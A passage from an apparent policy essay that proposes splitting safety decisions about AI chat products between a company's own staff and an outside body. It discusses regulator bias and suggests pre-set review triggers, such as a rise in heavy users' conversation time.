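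An outside body has its own bias. People blame a regulator for deaths from a product it allowed, but seldom for the benefits lost when it restricts one. Critics of the antidepressant warning and of RotaShield's withdrawal make this complaint. The body would need evidence from both bereaved families and contented users, because hearing from only one group would lead it to restrict too much or too little.

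The break-even calculation suggests dividing decisions between the company and an outside body. The company's safety staff should be able to take mild or urgent measures, such as adding a break reminder or withdrawing a faulty update, the same day and without anyone's permission. The outside body should decide on lasting restrictions that affect many people. It should also review any decision by the company to do nothing after a trigger, because commercial interest is most likely to prevail there. The existing AI laws don't provide for this, since most of their reporting duties concern catastrophes or suicide.

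The company would have to set the triggers before it saw the results. For example, it could commit to an outside review whenever a new version increases conversation time among its heaviest 1% of users by more than 20%. In some cases, the reviewers would find only programmers working to a deadline. In others, they might find people who have stopped going out, whom the company would have had a strong financial incentive to count as satisfied customers.
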